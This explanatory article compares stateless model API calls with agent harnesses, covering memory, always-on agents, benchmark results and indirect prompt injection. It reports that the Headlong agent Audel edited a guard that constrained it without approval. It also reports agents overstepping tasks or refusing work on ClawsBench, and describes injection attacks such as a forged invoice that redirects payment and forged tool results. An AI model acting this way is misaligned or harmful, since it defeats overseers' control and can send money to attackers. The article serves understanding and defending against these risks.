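# Stateless Model APIs and Persistent Agent Loops: How Deployment Changes What a Language Model Does

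## What a model call does and what an agent loop adds

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models in products like chat apps and also through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive text back. In its basic form the API is stateless, meaning that the server answers each request using only the contents of that request.

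Developers also put models inside larger programs, usually called harnesses, though many researchers call them "scaffolds". A harness assembles the model's input, carries out the commands in its output, stores notes and controls when the model runs again. A model and its harness together make an agent. Some agents work on one task for a few minutes, and others look after an inbox for months. The model may be the same one that answers single questions over the API. Much safety testing, though, consists of sending prompts to the model without a harness and scoring the text of its replies, so it is important to know how far those scores apply when the model runs inside one.

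### One request

Software first cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, its weights, which training has set and which ordinary use leaves alone. For any sequence of tokens the function returns a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

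p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting. When T is close to zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, and higher values spread the probability more evenly. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce different replies.

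Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives a simple example of a model call. The request asks for the Latin for "ant", offers three options, and ends with the start of an answer, "The answer is (". It limits the reply to one token. The input is 42 tokens long, and the model returns one token, the letter C. Only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a half-written answer like this. When Anthropic asks a newer model the same question and tells it to reply with the letter only, the response uses 32 output tokens because the model generates reasoning text first. That text counts as output even though the reply doesn't show it by default. Everything the model reads in one call, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results, has to fit into its context window. OpenAI counts the reply and the reasoning towards the same limit.

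A call ends when the reply is complete, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI also doesn't use API data to train later versions unless the customer explicitly consents.

### Why a chat seems to have a memory

A chatbot appears to remember what the user wrote ten minutes ago because the client (the app or script that calls the API) resends the whole conversation with every new message. In Anthropic's example, the first request contains a greeting and is 12 input tokens long. The second contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question, for a total of 30 input tokens.

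If each exchange adds k tokens, the nth request contains about nk tokens, and the model has processed roughly kn²/2 tokens in total. Fifty exchanges of 200 tokens leave a transcript of 10,000 tokens, but the model processes about 255,000 tokens across the fifty requests.

The client also controls the conversation history. Anthropic tells developers that earlier replies in the transcript "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write them themselves. Within a call, the model has no separate record to check the transcript against, so a reply it never gave is input like any other.

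Providers use caching to avoid reprocessing a long transcript from scratch for every request. For each token, the model computes intermediate numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server can keep these numbers for a while, and when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens, it loads them and computes only the rest. This changes the price and speed of a reply but not the probabilities the model computes. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a developer can fill the cache without getting a reply by setting the output limit to zero. The next reply costs more if the server drops its cache, but the model loses access to a message if the client drops it from the transcript, even if the server still has it cached.

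Providers now also offer to hold the transcript themselves. VentureBeat dates the shift to OpenAI's Responses API of March 2025, with Google following. The current terms differ a good deal:

- OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default. A developer can instead open a "conversation" object, to which the 30-day limit does not apply.
- Google stores every interaction by default, according to Google's *Interactions API*, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. Developers can switch storage off, but then they have to send the history themselves.
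- Anthropic's API remains stateless by default. A beta feature, message threads, holds a conversation on the server, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

With storage on, the client sends only the new message and an identifier for the earlier ones. *Multi-Turn Conversations*, from the German company Aleph Alpha, describes how a similar interface works. The server follows the chain of responses back, rebuilds the history in order, appends the new input and sends all of it to the model. The model call is therefore still stateless, but the server now stores the transcript. OpenAI accordingly charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain again on every turn.

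The stored history covers the conversation but may leave out the standing instructions. Developers using Google's API must resend the system instruction and the list of tools with each request if they want them to apply. According to *Compact a response*, part of OpenAI's API reference, instructions also do not carry over when a developer chains responses by identifier. If a developer assumed that the server had kept a rule such as "never agree to a price increase", the model would no longer receive that rule from the second message on.

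### The agent loop

In a chat, a person reads each reply and decides what to do about it. An agent hands part of that job to the harness. The model's output can now include a tool call, a structured piece of text that names an operation and its parameters, such as a command to run or an email to send. The harness executes it and feeds the result back. In outline:

```
context = instructions + task
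loop:
    action = model(context)              # one stateless call
    if action is a final answer: stop
    if permitted(action):
        result = execute(action)         # run a command, send an email
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    log(action, result)
    context = update(context, action, result)
```

The model appears in one line. The rest is ordinary code that the harness's developer wrote, and it greatly affects what the model can get done.

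The same thing in symbols: let cₜ be the context at step t, M the model with its fixed weights, aₜ the action and oₜ₊₁ the observation, meaning whatever the environment returns. Then

aₜ ~ M(cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where "~" means "sampled from" and U is the harness's rule for building the next input. A single API request is this process stopped after one action. In a chat, aₜ is a reply, oₜ₊₁ is the person's next message, and U glues both onto the end of the transcript. In a tool-using session, oₜ₊₁ comes from software for perhaps dozens of steps in a row, and the person sees the beginning and the end. Long sessions force U to leave something out, because the history outgrows the context window. A common answer is compaction, in which a shorter summary replaces the long history, at the risk of losing something that mattered.

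The notation also clarifies what a test of the bare model measures. A tester who sends a thousand prompts samples M at a thousand chosen contexts. At step 50 of an agent's run, the context results from 49 earlier actions and the environment's responses to them, and nobody chose it in advance. M is the same in both cases, but whether it behaves similarly depends on how much the agent's contexts resemble the tester's prompts, and that resemblance has to be measured.

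### Where the state lives

If M never changes, everything that carries over from one step to the next must be in the context, stored files, or the outside world.

The context lasts for one call, and the harness builds a new context for the next. A new session has none of the previous session's context unless the harness loads it. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* cites Anthropic's comparison of this to a software project run in shifts, where "each new engineer arrives with no memory of what happened" before.

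Files last longer, but they can still be lost. Anthropic warns developers that hosting agents with its Agent SDK, a kit for running the loop on their own machines, is different from hosting a wrapper around a stateless API. Each session is a long-lived process that keeps its transcript, memory files and other working files on the local disk. By default, all of these are lost when the container (the isolated environment the agent runs in) restarts. The SDK can copy transcripts to durable storage, but memory files have to be saved separately. If a developer saves only the transcripts, an agent can restart with its full transcript but without its memory files.

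Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a different design for the agents that the company hosts. A log outside the context window records every event of the session, and the harness fetches slices of it as needed, such as the few events before a given moment. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk at its 2026 conference, the motive was that one failed process in the earlier design could destroy the work accumulated over a long task. The new harness is stateless, so if it crashes, another copy can continue from the log. Researchers call the full sequence of inputs, outputs, actions and results in a run its trajectory, and the context at any moment is a selection from that trajectory.

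The rest of the state is in the outside world, such as the email in a supplier's inbox or the money that has left the account. Restoring an agent from a backup reverses none of this. The agent's files can also fail to match what has happened, for example when a process crashes after a payment has gone through but before the harness has logged it. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Kiran Prakash (2026), a director at the consultancy Thoughtworks, discusses one remedy, called "durable execution". The runtime records the result of each step that touches the outside world, so that after a failure the program can run again and skip the steps it has completed. This makes mismatches less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a crash can still happen between the payment and the recording of it.

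### Hosted agents and always-on agents

Developers choose how long the process runs. In its hosting guide, Anthropic suggests using a container for a single task when the job is something like extracting data from invoices, and keeping one running for an agent that sorts and answers incoming email. A customer support agent suits a hybrid container, which shuts down when idle and reloads its history when the customer returns.

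Deployers also choose who runs the loop. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs it, while the customer's application sends events and receives results. The tools can execute in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's machines. On 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta that lets customers run these agents in their own environment. The choice affects who holds the logs, and therefore who can oversee the agent.

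Always-on agents are at the far end of the range. Events or timers wake them over an indefinite period, and they carry stored state from run to run. OpenAI launched one such product, "dots", on 29 September 2026. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a post on another assistant vendor's blog, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and that when its user isn't giving it work, it reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools to look for something useful to do.

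Despite its name, an always-on agent "spends most of its time asleep" (Anthropic, *Building always-on agents*, 2026), meaning that no model call is in progress and nobody is paying for tokens. When an event arrives, the harness opens a session, the loop runs, the harness saves information about what happened, and everything stops until the next event. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (2026) describes a small platform that the developer Geert Baeke built on this principle. Keeping a container running for every assistant would have meant paying around the clock for software that waits 99% of the time, and starting a new container for each request would have lost the assistant's files. Baeke chose virtual machines that the platform suspends with their disks intact, so each assistant runs for a few minutes a day. The waits can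 be much longer in business use. Prakash describes an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods.

Anthropic breaks the machinery around such an agent into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox is a queue. A small handler writes each event to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background worker takes events from the list. Letting every event source call the agent directly would be simpler, but two events that arrive together could then start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox also tracks the status of each event and can discard duplicates. Discarding duplicates is a safety feature for an agent that pays bills, because an email that arrives twice could otherwise cause two payments.

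Timers start agent runs when no new input has arrived. Anthropic added scheduled runs to its hosted agents in a public beta on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). The same release let agents use passwords and keys without receiving them in readable form.

Memory is whatever the harness saves at the end of one run and loads at the start of a later one. Without it, the agent would handle each event with no information from earlier runs.

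Permissions determine which of an agent's actions go ahead. Anthropic's apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Changing one such setting can turn an agent that a person supervises into one that runs alone.

The outbox delivers finished work, questions and requests for approval to a person. In a chat, the reply appears on the user's screen. An agent may run when nobody is watching, so its harness needs a way to deliver messages and to hold any action that needs approval until someone answers.

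Anthropic attributes the recent popularity of these agents to better judgement in the newest models and to falling prices. It cites a long coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. Anthropic is a vendor describing its own market, but the point about price is plausible for agents that may make thousands of calls.

### Headlong: a loop that doesn't wait

*Headlong* (2026), an open-source harness from the Laude Institute and MIT, calls a model in an endless loop without waiting for a message. The prompt is along the lines of "your task is to choose the next thought given your past thoughts". The model can output reasoning, a script that the harness runs immediately, or both. A message from a person enters the same stream as another observation instead of starting a session, and the model's next outputs determine whether the person gets a reply.

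According to the README of *Headlong*, a minimal agent needs a loop that generates the next thought, a way to act, a way to record the trajectory, and a way to turn the trajectory into the context for the next call (U). These parts closely match the notation. Headlong is unusual in that oₜ₊₁ is often empty, so for long stretches the model's input consists largely of its own earlier output.

Each Headlong run ends and schedules the next one itself, so Laude's description of the agent as "never asleep" needs some qualification. In an ordinary always-on agent, an outside event or a preset timer triggers the next call instead. When nobody is writing to the agent, the pause between thoughts starts at 5 seconds and doubles each time up to a limit, and a new message resets it. The model keeps no state between these calls, just as in any other deployment. Running the agent with no one talking to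 it costs Laude $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day.

Laude ran a shared agent called Audel for several weeks. On 5 August 2026, Audel built a background process to bring related old entries back into its context. Late that night, without being asked, it checked the process, found that it had returned nothing since its creation, and repaired it. This took 48 minutes, and no person had approved any of it. Audel also accidentally shut down its own service three times, so the developers added a guard to prevent this. Two days later, Audel found that the guard was also blocking legitimate stops of other agents, and rewrote it to cover only its own service. The developers accepted both changes. These episodes show that a loop without a task can end up editing the code that constrains it. They don't show how often such things happen, because Laude picked them from one agent's log and says it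 judges the effect of its design changes mostly by impression.

### One model, two deployments

Most agents used in business are less unusual than Headlong, so the example from here on is a small company that buys packaging from a supplier. In the first deployment, an employee pastes the supplier's emails into a chat window and asks the model to draft replies. The employee reads and corrects each draft, then decides whether to send it.

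In the second deployment, the company connects the same model, with the same weights, to a harness that runs the inbox. Each incoming email starts a run, and a timer starts another every morning to check which bills are due. The harness gives the model tools for searching past orders, sending email and paying invoices, and the company has set all of them to "always allow".

Suppose an invoice for €4,180 arrives by email. The first context contains the company's instructions, the saved notes on this supplier and the email. The model outputs a tool call to look up the order, and the harness returns a price of €3,800. The next call produces an email asking about the difference, and the harness sends it. Another call writes a note that the question is open, and the run ends. Two days later the supplier replies that the cost of cardboard has gone up. A new run starts with a new context, and the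 model outputs either a payment or another question. It depends on that note for information about the earlier exchange.

| | Drafting replies on request | Running the inbox and paying invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Text that an employee selected and pasted | Any email that anyone sends, plus search results, saved notes and timer events |
| Outputs | A draft, which has no effect until someone sends it | Emails that go out and payments that leave the account |
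| Memory | The transcript of the current chat | Notes and logs that carry over for months, plus the effects of past actions |
| Number of calls | One per draft | Several per email; at five calls each and 40 emails a day, about 4,000 in a month of 20 working days |
| Who is watching | The employee, before anything happens | Nobody at the time; perhaps someone who reads the log later |

Users of Shortwave, an email program with a built-in AI assistant, repeatedly asked its team, "Can the AI just run automatically?", according to an Anthropic customer story. Some products start tasks on their own but wait for approval before finishing them. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved it.

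## How the harness changes what the model can do

The inbox agent in the packaging example could check the supplier's invoice only because its harness let it search past orders. A harness can also store intermediate results in files and load them when needed, so a task can involve far more material than one context window holds. It can split a task into smaller calls as well. In least-to-most prompting (Zhou et al., 2022), one call breaks a hard question into simpler ones, and later calls answer these in turn, each with the earlier answers in its input.

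Finally, a harness can check an output and try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time would solve it within five attempts 83% of the time. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because repeated attempts at a hard problem tend to fail in the same way. The harness also needs a way to recognise a successful attempt. It can run a test suite on code, but there is no such test for an email to a supplier.

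### What external memory adds in theory

Dale Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that adding storage can fundamentally change what a model can compute. A model with a fixed-length context window can receive only a finite number of different inputs. At temperature zero each input leads to one output, so a large enough table could in principle list the model's whole behaviour. Such a model is a finite automaton, and no finite automaton can do certain simple tasks on arbitrarily long inputs, such as checking whether all the brackets in a text match.

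A Turing machine also has a finite set of rules, but it has an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any possible computation. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine.

Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a store of named values and ran a short loop:

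1. Fetch the next prompt from the store and fill in any stored values it refers to.
2. Send the prompt to the model.
3. Find the assignments in the model's reply by simple pattern matching and write them to the store. One of them names the next prompt.
4. Repeat until the next prompt is "halt".

The prompts made the model apply the rules of a small universal machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. In state A with a 0 on the tape, for example, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state B. Each step depends only on the current state and symbol, so 29 different prompts cover every case, since one state does the same thing for both symbols. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the correct output every time. If the store matches the machine's tape before a step and the model's output is correct, the store still matches the tape afterward. By induction, the system can simulate any Turing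 machine on any input, with no change to the weights.

The proof shows that the fixed context window sets no limit in principle on what a model with external memory can compute, but we can infer little from it about how useful an agent will be. It assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. The model contributes 29 correct answers, which a 29-line table could also supply. Schuurmans also wrote the program, so the result doesn't show whether a model would find a program for a task that someone cares about. Every move along the tape requires a call to a model with 540 billion parameters. Even this was hard to achieve, since some other models failed and Flan-U-PaLM itself didn't reliably handle "if, then, else" instructions. The practical limits are reliability, cost and having the right program.

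Nearly two years later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, wrote that the pattern-matching code had weakened the earlier result because it did part of the computation. They removed the code. In their version, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a window at the start of a long string, the procedure adds the model's output to the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol. With a single prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. This is an unusual way to run a model, though, and something outside the context window still has to hold the growing string.

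### ClawsBench: office work with and without guidance

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) measures how much office agents' performance changes with guidance in the harness. Its 44 tasks run in working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive, so a mistaken deletion harms nobody. Fourteen tasks involve several services. In one, the agent has to read an on-call rota in a document, check the calendar for holidays, look through Slack for agreed swaps and post a new rota. After each run, a program scores what the agent did by comparing the services' databases with their earlier state, so the agent's own account of its work doesn't affect the score.

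Twenty tasks measure ordinary success, defined as a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. The other 24 give the agent an opportunity to cause harm, such as by sending confidential figures to an outsider or following an instruction hidden in a document. Scores on these tasks range from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and a harmful action can make the score negative. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs of these tasks that end with a negative score.

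The guidance had two parts. "Skill" files explained the commands for each service and loaded when the agent needed them. A general prompt added ten rules, five on safety and five on carrying out tasks, such as processing every item and not just the first few. The team tested six models in four harnesses. One was OpenClaw, which works with models from different companies, and the others were the coding agents Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex. There were 33 combinations of model, harness and guidance, and 7,224 runs in all. On OpenClaw, the results were:

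| Model | Success, no guidance | Success, full guidance | Unsafe actions, no guidance | Unsafe actions, full guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 4% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 0% | 23% |

Guidance raised success from 0–8% to 39–63%, while only ten points separated the top five models. That gap may be noise, since no pairwise difference among them was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

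Without the skill files, agents on OpenClaw scored near zero. They made up commands that didn't exist, and between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues call this an "information floor". A capable office worker couldn't use an undocumented command-line tool either. Without added guidance, GPT-5.4 reached 30% in Codex, which comes with its own tool definitions, compared with 1% on OpenClaw. With full guidance, the coding agents' success rates were within six points of OpenClaw's. The gain from guidance is probably overstated, because the team refined the guidance on the same tasks it used for the test. Still, anyone who tested these models only without guidance would have concluded that they couldn't do office work.

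Without guidance, Opus 4.6 took no unsafe actions because it got almost nothing done, so someone who tested the models only that way would have concluded that they were safe. With guidance, it had the highest success rate and tied for the highest unsafe action rate. The two rates come from different tasks. Staying safe often requires noticing a limit that the user didn't mention, perhaps one recorded in another document, and an agent that is good at completing work won't necessarily do that. When asked for a one-time clean-up of an inbox, Opus created more than 23 permanent filters. Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, found a note that forbade changes to some contracts until the client had been notified. It changed all five contracts anyway, because one of the safety rules told it to reject instructions embedded in documents and it classified the note as one of these.

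GPT-5.4's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model refused 39 runs on OpenClaw after reading a warning that authentication was disabled but continued after the same warning in Codex. Flash-Lite, the least successful model, also had an unsafe action rate of 23%, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus runs from 8% to 40%. The results therefore show that success on these tasks was a poor guide to safety, but not that more capable models are more dangerous.

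The harness also affected safety. Skill files tended to raise the unsafe action rate, and the general rules offset some of the rise. The rules made the increase 27.5 points smaller for Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI and 21.9 points smaller for Sonnet in Claude Code. When Flash-Lite had the skill files but not the rules, its unsafe action rate was 18% on OpenClaw and 48% in Gemini CLI. OpenClaw blocks every shell command that isn't on a list of six, unless someone approves an exception. Gemini CLI's safety design is "fail-open", which generally means an action goes ahead unless something stops it.

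### ARC-AGI-3: guidance without new facts

Most of the gain on ClawsBench came from information the agents had lacked, but harnesses can also help when the agent already has all the information. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

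Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran four versions of an agent based on Codex on 25 of these games:

- The baseline prompt told the agent to continue until it had completed the task.
- "Stop and report" changed that one instruction. It told the agent to stop and report whenever it ran into a problem or became unsure. No person read these reports. A script resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description.
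- The version with scripted restarts added one more change. After a lost game, the script restarted the level, and the prompt forbade the agent to do so itself.
- A specialised agent, built for ARC-AGI-3, sorted its observations by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how the game worked.

The score combines the levels an agent completes with how few actions it needs compared with people.

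| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

These changes gave the agent no new facts about the games. The task description already explained levels, attempts and when to restart, and the baseline prompt invited the agent to reorganise its files however it liked. Yet having the script handle restarts was enough to close between 34% and 60% of the gap between "stop and report" and the specialised agent. Rodionov suggests that an agent can have useful information without using it reliably, and that a pause gives it a chance to reread the description or drop a failing approach.

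A rival explanation is that the better versions did more computation. Their costs rose in the same order as their scores, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort the specialised agent cost almost seven times as much as the baseline. Rodionov's experiments can't separate the two explanations. Cost is also partly a result of success, since an agent that reaches more levels plays for longer.

A comparison by ARC Prize suggests that computation alone doesn't explain a harness's effect on performance. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on a partly private set of ARC-AGI-3 games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. With the second harness, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort. On the games Astra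 solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

The "stop and report" instruction had less effect on other benchmarks. On AGI Maze, a set of mazes, it raised scores in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. The same harness change can also help one model and hurt another. When the agents first worked through seven tutorial mazes, the scores of both GPT-5.5 versions fell, while GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort improved by a little over two points.

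### A text model as a robot controller

A language model can control a robot if its harness turns text into movement, and how the harness does this greatly affects what the model can do. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, connected several models to simulated and real robots in different ways. In some set-ups, the model chose motor forces at every step. In others, it wrote a control program in Python or gave high-level commands to a separate neural network that could already move the robot.

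Speed is one reason for the differences. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 adjustments a second, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to reply, so the researchers had to pause the simulation between calls to test direct control. A Python program avoids this delay because the model writes it once and it then runs at full speed. The best models wrote programs that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. When models moved a robot arm directly, by contrast, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks.

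Much of the progress between Claude generations on the simplest control problems came from retrying. Most models did about equally well on the first attempt, but newer ones improved more after seeing the results. Adding a language model to supervise a network trained to move the arm made overall performance worse than using the network alone, though the strongest models helped on tasks the network couldn't do by itself.

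By November, language models could do much more with a humanoid. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models that ran in coding-agent harnesses and controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model first had five practice episodes. The harness then started a fresh run for each of ten new scenes, carrying over only the files the model had written, such as notes and code.

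GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In July, none of the models that Berman and colleagues tested could get the same type of humanoid to stand up from the floor. The two tests used different tasks and set-ups, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from better models.

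Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in a robot-control index, ahead of systems designed for robots. Their results still depend on what the harness feeds back. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated contest in which researchers removed parts of a control harness one at a time. With the full harness, the robot put a block into a box in all four layouts they tried. Without the record of earlier steps, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts is a very small sample, but a stateless model would be expected to repeat itself when its input no longer shows what it has already tried.

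### Capability scores as lower bounds

A capability score measured with one harness is a lower bound on what the model can do, because another harness might get a higher score from the same model. The best possible score across all harnesses can be far higher, as the jump from 62.7% to 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 shows. People may discover this only after the model's release, when someone builds a better harness for the same weights.

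The choice of harness matters most when an evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous ability. A model's failure in a poor harness is weak evidence that it would fail in a good one. A convincing negative result requires a serious attempt to build a harness in which the model succeeds.

The bound can fail if the test is too generous. Some scores depend on help no real user would have, such as the paused simulation in the robot tests, and small samples can produce a high score by luck. A particular deployment can also perform below the score. Opus 4.6 completed 63% of ClawsBench's ordinary tasks with full guidance, but a company that connected it to OpenClaw without guidance should expect a rate closer to zero. ARC Prize now publishes and labels results from both of its harnesses, so readers can pick the figure that fits their question. It is harder to tell whether safety scores carry over from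 one set-up to another, because harnesses can't be ranked from worse to better for safety in the same way.

### Stronger models and simpler harnesses

Some evidence suggests that stronger models need less help of this kind, perhaps because they can work out useful procedures themselves. On ClawsBench, either the skill files or the general rules alone brought Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 to a success rate of roughly 55–60%, and adding the other helped little. Flash-Lite, a weaker model, benefited from both. Rodionov also cites Exgentic, which compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the agent design did.

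In Rodionov's results, the specialised agent's lead over the baseline shrinks from 25.6 points with the weakest configuration to 8.3 points with the strongest. But the strongest baseline already scores 89.6%, which leaves at most 10.4 points to gain. As a share of the points the baseline missed, the agent's gain rises from 35% to 79%, so by this measure the harness becomes more valuable as the model improves.

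GPT-6 Astra's results suggest a change in what the harness has to provide. The harness in which it scored up to 99.9% mainly keeps the model's reasoning available from one call to the next, and contains no procedures for playing particular games. In a third harness, which let Astra run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would move. Developers of earlier agents had to supply much of this organisation. Astra could produce it, but still needed somewhere to save the programs and a way to run them.

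## Live data as input: what reaches the model and whom it obeys

A harness also determines what outside text reaches the model. When the packaging company's agent runs the inbox, that text includes whatever anyone emails to the company's address. Some of those emails may contain instructions the company would never have given.

### How an email enters the context window

When the supplier's invoice arrives, the harness copies the email's text into a request, along with the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the saved notes. The server turns the request into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message starts and its role, such as system, user or tool. Any part of the sequence can affect the model's output.

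A language model has no separate channel for data. A program can send a database a command with placeholders and supply the values separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. In a model's input, even the role markers are tokens like the rest, and training determines how much they affect the output. Providers can stop outsiders from inserting real markers, but an email can still contain a sentence that imitates a system message.

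A blanket rule to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because much of the agent's job is to act on what emails ask for. An invoice is itself a request to pay a certain amount into a certain account. On ClawsBench, Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake when it dismissed a genuine note about contracts as an embedded instruction. The right treatment depends on who wrote each piece of text and what the company wants done with it:

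| Part of the input | Who wrote it | What the company wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | The company | Follow them |
| Tool descriptions | The harness's developer | Use them to call tools correctly |
| Saved notes | Earlier runs of the agent | Use them as information |
| Email and attached invoice | Anyone | Extract the facts and check them |
| Results of an order search | The company's database, including product descriptions typed by suppliers | Use the prices, ignore any instructions |

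Nothing in the model's architecture enforces the right-hand column.

Inputs in bare-model tests are usually much simpler. Anthropic's question about the Latin for "ant" is 42 tokens long, all of them part of the request. A safety test may consist of one harmful question from one author. The inbox agent's context can contain a long email thread, signatures, legal disclaimers and several search results, most of which have nothing to do with the bill. The request the agent should carry out may be a small part of the total.

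### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. OpenAI contrasts this with direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

An attacker might send the packaging company an invoice that looks like the supplier's, with added text telling the software that processes it to pay a different bank account. If the model outputs a payment to that account, the harness carries it out, because the company has set payments to "always allow". The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the company's computers. In the drafting deployment, the attacker would have had to fool an employee, though people fall for fake invoices too.

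Agents that browse the web read text from even more strangers. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them, including OpenAI's Operator. The harness sends the model the user's task along with the content of the current page, including comments and advertisements. The researchers assumed an attacker who could only post content on pages the agent might visit. In that content they hid instructions that looked like help with the user's task and didn't tell the agent to abandon it. The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of harm, such as leaking passwords or posting under the user's name. Developers have since trained newer models against such attacks.

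### Risky-Bench: where the hostile text comes in

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, compared attacks that enter an agent's input at different points. They started with ordinary tasks in a simulated service app: ordering food, finding restaurants and activities, and booking travel. They then modified the tasks so that an attack tried to make the agent break a safety rule, such as the rule against ordering food that contains a known allergen. There were 750 modified tasks, with 50 for each of five entry points in each of the three areas. The entry points represent three levels of access:

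- With access to the interface, an attacker can write the user's request or plant text in the environment, such as a tag on a shop's listing.
- With access to the agent's state, an attacker can alter its stored history or the results that tools return.
- With access to its controls, an attacker can change the system instructions.

GPT-4.1 judged whether each run broke the rule, and two people checked every verdict, correcting fewer than 5%. Overall attack success rates ranged from 25% to 60% across the seven agents.

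Planted text in the environment succeeded relatively rarely, in 11.1% of food-delivery tasks on average. Altered tool results were far more effective and led Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 to break the rules more than 80% of the time in all three areas. For example, after an agent had used the tool that creates an order, a forged status message could make it place the order without the user's confirmation. False entries in the history succeeded more than half the time against every agent except Claude Haiku 4.5. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents treat tool feedback and stored history as authoritative without checking them.

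An attacker has to compromise a tool to alter its output, whereas anyone can write a product description, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make tool results the greatest danger. In many real harnesses, though, tool output and third-party text are hard to separate. The inbox agent's order search is a company tool, but it returns product descriptions from suppliers.

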